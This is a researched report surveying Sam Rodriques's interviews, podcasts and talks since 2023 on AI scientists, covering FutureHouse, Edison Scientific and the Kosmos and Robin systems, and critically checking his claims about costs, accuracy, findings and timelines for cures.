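# Sam Rodriques on AI for science: interviews, podcasts and talks since 2023

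## Who is Sam Rodriques, and where has he spoken about AI and science?

Sam Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who runs two linked organisations in San Francisco, the nonprofit FutureHouse and the company Edison Scientific, which build AI systems to carry out scientific research, chiefly in biology. He began in quantum information theory but, according to Freethink's November 2024 interview *Can we automate science?*, left because he felt that physics had too few unsolved problems remaining. He completed his PhD in physics at MIT in 2019, and the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Samuel Rodriques*, credits him with several inventions there for studying the brain. His FutureHouse staff page, *Sam Rodriques*, also lists work on gene therapy, nanofabrication and spatial transcriptomics (measuring which genes are active at each point in a tissue). In 2021 he founded the Applied Biotechnology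 Laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, according to *BioML Seminar 6*, BioML @ Berkeley's notice for one of his talks. He also proposed the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit with a fixed term and set milestones, for projects too large for a university lab and unsuited to a company. In *Sam Rodriques*, his profile page at the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, he lists nine problems that interest him, including regenerating limbs, putting people into hibernation and, seventh on the list, speeding up science with machine learning.

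Rodriques (2023) announced FutureHouse on 1 November 2023 in *Announcing FutureHouse*, which described a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, backed it. Andrew White, a chemical engineer who had helped to build ChemCrow, a language-model system that designs and carries out chemical reactions, joined as head of science; later texts call him and Rodriques co-founders. In March 2025, Rodriques told Bryan Duoto, in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, that commercial demand would probably require a for-profit spinout at some point. Edison Scientific was spun out that November, with Rodriques as chief executive. The month comes from a weak source, YesPress' *Samuel Rodriques*, but it fits with Hard Fork's *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), a podcast episode of 26 December in which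 the hosts said that Edison had launched its AI scientist "last month".

### The terms he uses

Nearly all of Rodriques's interviews centre on the idea of an "AI scientist", an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as forming hypotheses, reading papers and analysing data, with little human direction. In the 2023 launch statement he wrote of systems that would "reason scientifically on their own", but conceded that no AI of the time could complete even the simplest tasks on FutureHouse's internal list, one of which was to design the short DNA strands needed for a routine cloning job. Two years later he told Hard Fork that Edison's new system was the first of theirs that really felt like an AI scientist to work with. The phrase mostly refers to a goal in his earlier interviews, but by the end of 2025 it also refers to a product.

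An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps to reach a goal. Rodriques gave Freethink the example of FutureHouse's literature agent, which runs a search, checks the results, and keeps searching until they appear sufficient to answer the question. White began his explanation to Duoto with the crow, FutureHouse's mascot. Critics had likened language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear. White and his colleagues found that a model's answers improved considerably when it could use a calculator or chemistry software. Crows also use tools, which explains names such as ChemCrow and WikiCrow. WikiCrow writes encyclopedia-style articles about human proteins.

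FutureHouse planned from the start to run a wet lab, where people or robots handle cells, chemicals and other physical samples, because Rodriques holds that nobody can claim to do biology without testing hypotheses in a lab. In 2024 its human staff still did most of that work, and he told Freethink that each of its robots could do only one thing.

Three of the systems come up repeatedly. PaperQA2, from 2024, is FutureHouse's agent for searching and summarising scientific papers. Robin, from 2025, combined several FutureHouse agents into one system and proposed an existing drug as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a cause of blindness. Kosmos, which Edison released in November 2025 as Robin's successor, takes a research objective and a data set, runs for about twelve hours, and returns findings for scientists to check.

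### The appearances

Rodriques has explained these systems to machine-learning researchers, science journalists, technology podcasters and investors. He spoke at the Flatiron Institute, a centre for computational science in New York, on 5 March 2024. That date comes from the series schedule, the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Talks*, because the notice with his title and abstract, the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar*, is undated. The Foresight Institute's fourteen-minute podcast *AI for Scientific Progress* (2025) is dated 14 March 2025. This is almost certainly the release date, because the institute's page lists a talk of the same title at its Vision Weekend in 2024.

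Much of the rest is print journalism. Helen Pearson quoted him in a late 2024 *Nature* feature on whether AI can review the scientific literature, and the newsletter Decoding Bio interviewed him in January 2025 for "Scaling Biology 003". In mid-2025, Winn profiled FutureHouse for MIT News in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. FutureHouse then announced an award in *FutureHouse Co-Founder and CEO Sam Rodriques Named to the TIME100 AI* (2025), and in October *Nature* went back to him for an article on whether AI could make Nobel-worthy discoveries. Lukas Biewald conducted the latest long interview in the table, Gradient Dissent's *He Raised $70M to Cure Every Disease With AI* (2026).

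| Date | Host | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | FutureHouse (Rodriques) | Launch statement in his own words | The plan for an AI scientist in biology |
| 5 March 2024 | Flatiron Institute (Simons Foundation) | Seminar, with a written abstract | Automating research; WikiCrow |
| November 2024 | Freethink | Edited questions and answers | PaperQA2, laboratory robots, whether AI can have new ideas |
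| Late 2024 | *Nature* (Helen Pearson) | Article quoting him | AI that reviews the literature |
| 2024, released 14 March 2025 | Foresight Institute | Talk, as audio | AI for scientific progress |
| January 2025 | Decoding Bio | Interview, "Scaling Biology 003" | FutureHouse and AI in biology |
| 19 March 2025 | Asimov Press (Duoto) | Edited questions and answers, with Andrew White | How FutureHouse builds and tests its agents |
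| Mid-2025 | MIT News (Winn) | Article quoting him | FutureHouse's platform of agents |
| 2025 | Foresight Institute | Workshop talk, as a recording | Building an AI scientist |
| 28 August 2025 | TIME100 AI (Rodriques) | Award notice | FutureHouse's year |
| October 2025 | *Nature* | Article quoting him | AI and Nobel-level discoveries |
| 26 December 2025 | Hard Fork | Podcast, 39 minutes, with a machine transcript | Kosmos, and hype about AI in science |
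| 2026 | Milken Global Conference (Milken Institute) | Conference speaker, with a biography | Kosmos and new medicines, in the biography |
| 26 May 2026 | Gradient Dissent | Podcast, 75 minutes, as audio with show notes | Drug discovery, and the future of human scientists |

A few other items have no firm date, including the Berkeley seminar already mentioned; *Building an AI Scientist*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, whose fellowship programme once supported him; and *Inside the lab training AI to cure diseases*, a short Freethink video that is separate from the written Freethink interview. Searching under several spellings of his surname may turn up more, since the Simons Foundation spells it "Rodrigues" and the Hertz Foundation uses both "Rodriguez" and "Rodriques" on one page.

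### How reliable each record is

The launch statement is the safest source for Rodriques's exact wording because he wrote it, but it is also a fundraising and recruiting document, and no interviewer challenged his claims. The TIME100 notice also has his byline, but it refers to him in the third person and mostly lists FutureHouse's achievements, including agents that work "at superhuman levels". It is good evidence of what FutureHouse wanted to announce in August 2025, but it gives little sense of how he would defend those claims.

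Freethink and Asimov Press both edited their interviews with Rodriques for clarity and length, so his meaning is usually plain and they are good sources for short, clean quotations. But editing can introduce errors. In the Asimov Press text, Rodriques places his first thoughts about an AI scientist "a little bit before ChatGPT came out in September 2022". ChatGPT came out that November, so September is probably when he was having those thoughts, and the punctuation attaches the month to the wrong event. Duoto also says in a question that FutureHouse launched "a bit more than two years ago", when the public launch was sixteen months earlier. These slips don't change any argument, but they would introduce errors into a timeline based on the interview alone.

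In a news article, the reporter chooses the quotes and supplies their context. Winn's profile quotes Rodriques as saying "Natural language is the real language of science" to contrast FutureHouse's approach with models trained on DNA and protein sequences. The statement in the same article that FutureHouse's agents can break through the biggest bottlenecks in science is Winn's summary of what both founders believe. The two *Nature* pieces also need to be read with attention to which words are Rodriques's and which are the reporter's.

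Rodriques's Gradient Dissent interview with Biewald has not been transcribed, and its show notes are a guide to the topics and little else. They say he left physics because "there were no unsolved problems left". In Freethink's version, eighteen months earlier, there were not enough of them, and he went on to say that biology has mysteries that are "actually accessible", a more modest and sensible claim. The episode's title, about curing every disease, is also the producers' wording. Five months before the episode, he had told the hosts of Hard Fork that curing all diseases within a decade was a "crazy" forecast.

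Hard Fork is the most useful record and also the messiest. Its hosts, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, questioned Rodriques at length about cost, reliability and hype, and he answered off the cuff. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which renders Rodriques as "Rodriguez", Kosmos as "Cosmos" and Roose as "Russo". Where he names the key advance in Kosmos, it reads "the real on-mob", presumably "unlock". The meaning is nearly always clear, but the exact words need checking against the audio before anyone relies on them.

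There are no speaker labels either, so a reader has to work out from context who is talking. For example, one of the hosts wants an AI scientist to "hallucinate a little bit", and a reader could easily attribute the line to Rodriques. The host is addressing him about "your" model, and Rodriques agrees and compares the idea to adding noise.

The summary and pulled quotations above the transcript are even less reliable. In one quotation, he says that if a drug completely halted ageing in humans, nobody would know for ten years. In the transcript, he limits this to people between about 25 and 65, which matters because a drug that stopped ageing in 85-year-olds ought to show its effect much sooner. The summary also takes a remark about the previous summer to refer to 2024 instead of 2025.

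Andrew White has also given long interviews, including Latent Space's *Automating Science* (2026), The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House* and The Existential Hope Podcast's *Andrew White on Building an AI Scientist to Automate Discovery*. He describes the same systems as Rodriques, often in more technical detail, and the two men are easy to confuse. One automated podcast index, StationLM's *Sam Rodriguez*, files White's Latent Space episode under Rodriques's misspelt name. White's interviews are evidence about FutureHouse and Edison but not direct evidence of Rodriques's views, though the two may well agree.

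The joint interview with Duoto labels each answer by speaker, which makes it the best source for distinguishing Rodriques's statements from White's. White gave the test scores, including the claim that FutureHouse's models reached 90 percent on a set of hard questions about the literature where paid biologists scored about 67. He then cautioned that such questions are closer to trivia than to real science. When Duoto asked what had proved easier or harder than expected, both men complained about engineering. Rodriques added that the thinking had been surprisingly easy for the models, which he called "exceptionally good" at forming hypotheses and drawing conclusions. White said he had expected most things to be hard, and recalled that nearly doubling the performance of the first PaperQA took about a year of improvements to document parsing and the search for open-access papers, with no breakthrough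 in the algorithm.

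## What does he want to automate, and how does he plan to do it?

Rodriques wants to automate the thinking in science first, and expects lab work to follow. He told Freethink that science made great progress in the twentieth century but has slowed in this one, partly because there is now too much knowledge for people to sift. In biology, he said, many inventions never reach the clinic, and it is hard to pick out the insights that would change patients' lives. The idea goes back to his doctoral research on the brain. He told Winn that even if neuroscientists already had all the information they needed, they wouldn't know it, because nobody has time to read all the papers, or could combine them into a theory if they did.

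He described the slowdown as an impression and gave neither interviewer a measurement of it. He also accepts that it has other causes. When the hosts of Hard Fork suggested that clinical trials delay new drugs more than a shortage of discoveries does, he agreed that trials are the bottleneck. But trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he thought it absurd to suppose that drug companies plan every one as well as existing knowledge allows. By that argument, better reading and analysis would be useful even if trials ran no faster.

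### Language models and biology models

Rodriques told Winn that models trained on DNA or protein sequences are powerful, but that discoveries "aren't represented in DNA or proteins". Scientists state hypotheses and reason about them in ordinary language, so he thinks a system that does science has to work in language too.

He gave Duoto a more technical version of the argument. Some problems have a well-structured space of possible answers. A protein is a string of amino acids, for example, and an experimenter adjusting chemical concentrations has a few quantities to vary. Older AI methods handle these problems well. One of them, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try. A hypothesis, by contrast, can be about anything. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) mention asking the system why the entorhinal cortex, a brain region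 that Alzheimer's disease affects early, is so vulnerable to ageing. Nobody can list every possible answer to that question and search the list. Rodriques calls such problems "poorly structured spaces", and expects the revolution to come from language models' ability to work in them.

On Hard Fork he explained the same idea by distinguishing AI systems by what they model. He said that language models model human language, and because people put their thoughts into language, building them also produced something that thinks like a human "in some sense". He divided AI for science into models of the natural world, such as programs that predict a protein's shape or generate a new antibody, and models of the process of doing science, which FutureHouse and Edison build. He was also enthusiastic about the biology models and called the new ability to design proteins from scratch "huge". He admired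 the models called "virtual cells" but thought the name oversold them.

Rodriques's distinction between AI scientists and biology models describes research programmes better than finished products. In *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, Rodriques (2026) says that the 2026 version of Kosmos, a language-model agent, can run AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures. White and colleagues also describe Kosmos training a neural network to predict how the human body metabolises drugs. In these cases the language model chooses the question and a specialised model does the calculation. This fits Rodriques's view of language as the medium of scientific reasoning, but it also means his AI scientist depends on progress in the biology models he contrasts it with.

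### Why thinking comes before lab work

Rodriques told Duoto that the biggest opportunities for automation are "on the cognitive side", though many people assume that FutureHouse concentrates on the wet lab. He explained the difference with an analogy about cars. A company that wants to make 100,000 cars builds an assembly line of specialised robots, and has to throw some of them out if it changes the size of the wheels. Someone who has never built a car buys a machine shop and makes a single car. Basic research is mostly like building that first car, since a graduate student may do an experiment once and discover something from it, so large, fixed robotic systems are badly suited to it.

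A general-purpose robot would suit it better, so FutureHouse became interested in humanoid robots, which come closer to the way a person moves around a lab and switches between jobs. But Rodriques thinks that perception is a serious obstacle. Biologists constantly do things like tilting a tube towards the light at just the right angle to see what is in it, and a robot with a camera finds this very hard. Duoto brought up an incident in Rodriques's laboratory, where a broken gasket had leached a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results. The human team had missed the fault, at least at first, and Rodriques replied that a robot without human-like senses would struggle to detect such a problem too.

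He also argues from evolution. Animals have been refining their senses and movements since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, while human-style cognition has had only a few million years. So he isn't surprised that AI should match human thinking before robots match human hands and eyes. A similar observation is known in robotics as Moravec's paradox. His argument is suggestive, but engineers don't have to solve problems in the order that evolution did. Rodriques was more careful with Freethink, where he attributed the idea to "some people" and said the reasons were open to debate.

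He does think AI should soon beat people at one kind of lab work, high-throughput experiments. The hardest part of these for a human is often remembering dozens of different conditions at once, which is easy for software. FutureHouse wanted to build what he called the "cognition layer" above the experiments, which would decide what to test while people, and eventually robots, carried out the physical work.

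In 2024 Rodriques told Freethink he was "optimistic" that the first useful lab robots could arrive within five years, or by late 2029. They would fit into existing labs, handle pipettes and load plates into centrifuges. He thought robots that could pick up a mouse, anaesthetise it and inject its tail vein were much further off. At the end of 2025 he told Hard Fork that lab robotics would be "totally transformative" but that the technology was "not at all there yet".

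Investors have since put a lot of money into lab automation. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, raised $215 million for a company that plans an automated American lab for drug chemistry, work that now goes to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). The funding reflects investors' expectations, but it isn't evidence that a robot can walk up to an ordinary bench and use the equipment on it. A lab built for one branch of chemistry may also be closer to Rodriques's assembly line than to his machine shop. His five-year hope has three years left, and so far there is little to judge it by.

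The slow progress in the lab matters for his plan because a hypothesis in biology is of little use until someone tests it. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". A biomedical test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question, whereas in mathematics a computer can often check a candidate answer at once and at negligible cost. If AI produces hypotheses faster than labs can test them, the queue for testing will grow, unless AI also gets better at choosing which ones to test.

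### What happens in a Kosmos run

On Hard Fork, Rodriques divided science into deciding what data to gather, gathering it, and drawing conclusions from it. He said Kosmos is aimed at the last. His example of a user was himself in 2019, when he spent six months at his desk analysing a gigantic data set and reading papers to finish his PhD.

Kosmos takes a research objective and a data set and works in cycles, according to Scripps AI Enablement's summary of the technical report, *Kosmos*, by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025). In each cycle it assigns up to ten tasks to copies of two agents, one that analyses data and one that searches the literature. Summaries of their results go into the structured world model, a shared record that Kosmos uses to set the next round of tasks. Once it rates the objective as complete, it writes up the findings. Kosmos uses language models from OpenAI, Google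 and Anthropic, plus some of Edison's own for specific jobs.

The shared record lets agents work on longer tasks. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent on a long task eventually loses information from earlier in its work. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write in *Kosmos*, the launch post, that this limit restricted earlier systems such as Robin. With the world model, hundreds of agent runs can pursue one objective over tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and no single agent has to hold all of that text.

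White and colleagues later defined the term differently, as the agent's predictions of how an experiment will turn out. One system could contain both these predictions and a record of findings. A working simulation of a cell is different from both, and Rodriques told Hard Fork that it is still very far away.

He said that in an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. The launch post gives the same figures, and the Scripps summary splits them between 166 data-analysis runs and 36 literature runs, which averages about 250 lines of code per analysis and 42 papers per literature search. Rodriques said that a run of Anthropic's Claude might produce "a few hundred lines", so each analysis inside Kosmos is about as long as an ordinary agent's. Kosmos is unusual in coordinating about 200 agent runs.

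These numbers all come from Edison and measure effort rather than quality. Rodriques and Hinks warned that Kosmos often goes "down rabbit holes", pursuing statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, and that this is more likely the longer it runs.

The running time is less certain. Rodriques told Hard Fork "12 hours or so", the launch post compares a day of Kosmos with months of human work, and White and colleagues recalled that the original version "worked for days". Twelve hours is probably typical, with some runs taking much longer.

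### What a run costs

The $200 price was accurate when he gave it. Edison charged 200 credits at a dollar each, and Rodriques told the hosts that this was a promotional price and would go up. He thought it was small compared with the $5,000 or $10,000 a scientist might spend gathering the data. But Rodriques and Hinks wrote that their own team often ran Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample different lines of inquiry, and a scientist who did the same would pay for each run.

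Regular users could pay much less. By April 2026, Edison Scientific's *Get Edison* offered "founding" subscribers 650 credits a month for $200, enough for three runs at about $67 each. Students and academics with a .edu email address got the same number of credits free. In May, Rodriques closed the founding subscription to new customers and replaced the academics' monthly credits with a single grant of 2,000, enough for ten runs of the original system. In June, Edison Scientific's *Agents* still listed that system, as "Kosmos Legacy", at 200 credits.

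Scientists have to apply for access to the new Kosmos. Rodriques announced it without a price but promised new subscriptions in the coming months. The $200 price therefore applies to the earlier version, which Edison says it will keep available only for a limited time.

White and colleagues admit that the old Kosmos could do more work than a question needed. When someone asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin (an allergy medicine) in one day, it used patents and clinical trial results to build a complex model of how the drug moves through the body. The new version discusses the approach with the user, takes feedback during the work and can start ten literature searches at once. It also writes whatever code it needs, whereas the old one sent tasks to agents with hand-built sets of tools.

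### The nonprofit and the company

Duoto asked why FutureHouse wasn't a focused research organization, the model Rodriques had proposed. Rodriques replied that in spirit it very much was. But the formal model came with five years of funding, a particular scale and set milestones, which he said were there to make it "palatable to a certain set of funders". The idea of an AI scientist was too new and nebulous for FutureHouse to write clear milestones, and FutureHouse found funding without the five-year limit.

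He also told Duoto that the organization was a nonprofit because he did not want to end up in a "commercialization cycle" in which the need to sell affected the quality of the technology. He said the aim was to automate research, not to create productivity tools. In the same interview, he foresaw a for-profit spinout and pointed out that universities create spinouts all the time. These positions are compatible if the nonprofit keeps the basic research and the company handles the selling.

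Rodriques and White describe roughly that arrangement in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, published on 5 November 2025, the day Kosmos launched. FutureHouse had opened its platform of agents that May, and users had since sent a large number of requests for higher usage limits. Executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had also been in touch. The founders did not think philanthropic money should pay for billing systems and customer support, and for-profit investors could supply more capital faster. Part of the staff moved to Edison, while FutureHouse continued to build AI scientists for foundational biology.

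Rodriques and White said they would run both FutureHouse and Edison "for the time being", with strict controls against self-dealing and private benefit. They did not describe the controls or say whether FutureHouse would own any of Edison. White later introduced himself to Latent Space as running two startups, a nonprofit research lab and a venture-backed company.

Edison's first investment round followed on 18 December. In *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, Rodriques and White (2025) listed Triatomic Capital and Spark Capital as lead investors, alongside an unnamed American biotech investor. The individual backers included unnamed chief executives of several leading AI labs. Kosmos runs on models from such labs, so some of Edison's investors may also be its suppliers.

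Eight days later, the Hard Fork hosts introduced Rodriques as the head of a nonprofit with a for-profit spinout. "Where have I heard that before?" one of them asked, and suggested he come back "when he has his board coup". They were alluding to OpenAI, whose nonprofit board briefly dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Rodriques hadn't yet joined the conversation, so he didn't respond. The question behind the joke is serious, because the same two people decide what the nonprofit gives away and what the company sells.

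Since then, Edison has done business mostly with the drug industry. In May 2026 it agreed to build Kosmos into research at Incyte, an American drug company. In June it formed a partnership with Population Health Partners, a firm that creates biotech companies, according to *Creating Novel Biotechs Focused on Population-Scale Diseases* (Rodriques, 2026). The two intend to build companies that develop medicines for cardiovascular, inflammatory lung and gastrointestinal disease, starting with a drug already in clinical development. Kosmos will also help write the applications that companies must file before testing a new drug in people. Edison made a deal with Pfizer in October, according to a news item on Simplify's *Edison Scientific* page.

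In 2025 Rodriques worried that commerce would affect the quality of the technology. There is no evidence in these deals that it has, but its effect on Edison's priorities is easier to see. In May 2026 he wrote that Edison had redesigned Kosmos "to meet the needs of Incyte and future biopharma partners", and in the same post he announced the end of academics' monthly credits. Edison's literature and data-analysis agents remain open to everyone, with ten free credits a month, and Rodriques promised academics a new free tier within a few months.

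## How fast does he expect discoveries and cures, and how do his claims hold up?

Rodriques expects AI to produce important discoveries within a few years, but thinks cures will take decades. In December 2025 the hosts of Hard Fork asked him about AI company leaders who say that AI could cure all or most diseases within a decade or two. He called a decade "crazy" and said he was happy to take a strong stance because everyone would win if he was wrong.

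His reasons mostly concern the practical work of testing drugs in people. Researchers can cure an "astronomical" number of diseases in mice because they can just run the experiments. In humans, even a team that already has the right molecule has to make it in large amounts and at a high enough grade. It then has to get to know the doctors, find willing patients (who are scarce for many diseases), give them the drug and wait. Ageing is the extreme case, since he thinks it would take five to ten years to tell whether a drug had stopped it in people of working age. When a host wondered whether listeners would blame the regulators, Rodriques said the process would be slow "even with no regulation".

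He also argued that some of the necessary facts are missing. He doesn't expect a future GPT-7 to be able to say how to cure Alzheimer's, because he doubts that people know enough about the disease for anyone to work out a cure, even with "infinite intelligence". A perfect reasoner could plan the best possible experiment, but someone would still have to run it. This limits his own product too, since Kosmos looks for discoveries in data that scientists have already collected.

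The forecasts he was rejecting are more qualified than the hosts' summary suggests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, counting from when very powerful AI exists. He also addressed the slowness of clinical trials, which he thinks is largely because so many drugs barely work that it takes a big study to detect any effect. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, perhaps in the next decade or so.

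Rodriques called curing every disease in 30 years "very plausible", though he added that nobody knows whether it is possible. His estimate is therefore not very far from a prediction of 20 years. Amodei's point about trials applies well to drugs with large, quick effects, but much less to drugs for ageing or dementia, where even an excellent drug may need years to show a benefit.

Rodriques said he could be wrong if AI finds biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that can stand in for a slower clinical outcome, and drug developers then stop running full trials. He called this "not crazy". It would remove much of the waiting, but researchers first have to show that changing the biomarker really changes the outcome. In the late 1980s, a large American trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also raised the death rate. Proving a biomarker usually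 takes a trial, so it could still take years even if AI proposed good ones quickly.

### Six months of work, 80 percent right

Rodriques told the Hard Fork hosts that one Kosmos run does about six months of a PhD student's or postdoc's work, and that he didn't believe the number at first. He said Edison had given Kosmos the data behind some academics' unpublished results, and that Kosmos found the same things overnight. The academics then said how long the work had taken them.

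Rodriques and Hinks give a different account in writing. They say the six-month figure comes from a poll of seven beta users, who saw what Kosmos had produced and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. The average estimate was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. The comparison Rodriques described on air was a separate check on three findings, which gave a figure of about four months.

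Edison based a third estimate on the volume of work. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each takes 375 hours, and running 166 data analyses at two hours each takes another 332. The total is 707 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work. This assumes that a person would read every paper and run every analysis that Kosmos did, but a good scientist would skip many of the useless ones.

The comparison with work people had actually done is the best of the three, although Rodriques and Hinks concede that nobody knows what share of the scientists' time went into it. "Several months" is a reasonable description of a successful run on suitable data. Six months is the high end, and all of these figures are before deducting the time a scientist then spends understanding and checking the result.

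The 80 percent figure comes from a test in which outside scientists graded 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. Mitchener and colleagues asked them to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The graders found support for 79.4 percent of the statements. When a badly formed statement left a grader unsure, the team clarified it and asked again, which may have raised the score a little.

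Accuracy was 85.5 percent (47 of 55) for statements from data analysis and 82.1 percent (23 of 28) for those from the literature, but 57.9 percent (11 of 19) for those that interpreted the evidence. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

Rodriques said on air that about 80 percent of Kosmos's "insights" are right, and the launch post applies the same figure to its "conclusions". But most of the statements tested were supporting facts. The interpretive statements are closest to what people usually mean by insights, and little more than half of those were right.

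Errors also compound. If a conclusion needs five independent statements, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, all five are true only about 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). At the measured accuracy rates, two statements from data, two from the literature and one interpretation would all be true about 29 percent of the time. Errors may cluster in practice, which would improve the odds, and a conclusion can still hold despite a mistake in a minor detail. Still, a discovery in a Kosmos report typically contains 25 claims, so a reader should expect about five of them to be wrong.

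Rodriques counters that a human colleague would be right at a similar rate, and that checking work is always much faster than producing it. Both claims are plausible, but Mitchener and colleagues did not give the graders any human reports for comparison, so the first is only his impression.

### The seven findings

Rodriques told Hard Fork that AI was already making new discoveries, and cited the seven findings in the Kosmos paper. He counted three as replications and four as new contributions. In the paper, Mitchener and colleagues use finer categories.

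| Finding | Type, according to Mitchener and colleagues | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, to save energy | Replication | Nearly the same effect sizes as the human analysis |
| Humidity during heating largely decides how well perovskite solar cells work | Replication | Agreement with a human study |
| Neurons' connection counts follow the same statistical pattern in several species | Replication | Same result with models trained before the human paper appeared |
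| High levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | New support for a known finding | A human analysis of the same data chose the same protein |
| A DNA variant may protect against type 2 diabetes through the gene SSR1 | New support for a known finding | Other public data sets |
| Proteins around neurons decline after the protein tau builds up in Alzheimer's disease | New method | Repeated analyses and a second data set |
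| Ageing neurons lose enzymes that keep an "eat me" signal off their surface | New discovery | Separate mouse and human data sets |

Only the last is a discovery that, in their account, the human researchers had missed. It concerns the entorhinal cortex, which Alzheimer's affects early. Kosmos first found that one of a group of enzymes called flippases was declining with age. It then checked whether others made up for the loss, and found that nine more were declining too. It proposed that this leaves neurons exposed and that the brain's immune cells then attack them, and it found that the immune cells' clearance genes had become more active. The hypothesis is good and several data sets support it, but the evidence is about gene activity, and nobody had yet shown immune cells eating the neurons for this reason. Edison said at launch that it was testing the idea in the lab.

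The way the scientists prepared the data also affected Kosmos's results in preliminary runs for three of the seven findings.

### The diabetes finding, step by step

When the hosts asked for the most impressive discovery, Rodriques chose the one about diabetes. Geneticists have linked thousands of DNA variants to type 2 diabetes but rarely know how each one acts. Edison gave Kosmos a table of public data on 7,925 variants and asked it how some of them protect people.

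Kosmos created a score to rank the variants. It multiplied the probability that a variant itself causes the statistical link by one plus the points for supporting evidence. A variant could earn up to three points if data on gene activity, protein levels and DNA accessibility all agreed, and two more for signs that it changes where a protein binds. The top variant, rs9379084, scored 6.0, the maximum. Kosmos then proposed that this variant strengthens the binding of a protein called ATF3, which changes the activity of SSR1, a gene involved in insulin secretion.

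The evidence for ATF3 is the weakest. Kosmos used several databases to test whether the five genes near the variant were known targets of any of twelve binding proteins. One result was significant (p = 0.042), and it rested on two of the five genes. Mitchener and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons, and without one, a result this close to the usual 0.05 threshold can easily arise by chance. The ATF3 data also came from a blood cell line, not the pancreas.

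One check on the score is partly circular. High-scoring variants were 3.3 times as likely as low-scoring ones to have laboratory evidence of protein binding, but the formula gives a point for that evidence. The case for SSR1 itself is stronger, because separate pancreas data suggest that the variant lies in DNA that regulates SSR1, and other researchers had already linked the gene to insulin in cells and animals.

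Rodriques made one factual error when he told the hosts that the variant was "not in a gene". Mitchener and colleagues call it a missense variant, which changes a protein and so must lie inside a gene. The altered protein might therefore give the protection, and SSR1 might have little to do with it. Rodriques also said that his team had validated the finding, but they only consulted other data sets and did not change the variant in living cells. He thought the finding was unlikely to lead to a new drug target.

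### What counts as a finding?

By 2026, Rodriques's Milken Institute speaker biography credited Kosmos with "more than 10,000 novel scientific findings" since its launch. The biography does not define a finding. A run normally ends with three or four discovery reports, so if each report counts as one finding, 10,000 findings would take roughly 2,500 to 3,300 runs.

That would measure how much people use Kosmos. It can hardly be a count of confirmed discoveries, because Mitchener and colleagues wrote that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, and that experts need a lot of time to do it by hand. Edison could make the number more convincing by publishing how many findings someone has tested and how many passed.

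### Robin's drug for blindness

The work with Robin, the earlier system, included a laboratory experiment, which most of Kosmos's findings lack. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. Robin read 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms and ranked ways to test them. The top choice was to help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, swallow and digest debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and listed 30 existing drugs that might do this, and a language model ranked them.

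The researchers tested the top five drugs on ARPE-19 cells, a line of human retinal cells that grows in dishes. One of them, Y-27632, worked. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin analysed the data and suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity, as well as more drugs to test. The team tested ten of these drugs, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

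Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues wrote in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that humans did the physical experiments but the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". This is a little too strong. Robin suggested feeding the cells fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had them available. They also told Robin what type of analysis to run, and its data agent relied heavily on instructions written by experts. Robin used its tools in almost the same order every time, so the team eventually rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. However, Robin chose the mechanism and the drugs, which people usually regard as the idea.

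Robin's estimate of the effect fell between versions of the paper. In the 2025 preprint, ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold by Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold by a human analysis of the same experiment. In the version that *Nature* published in May 2026, Robin's figure is 1.89 and the human one is still 1.75, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *Put the Lab in the Loop*. The drug still increased uptake, but Robin's first figure greatly overstated the effect.

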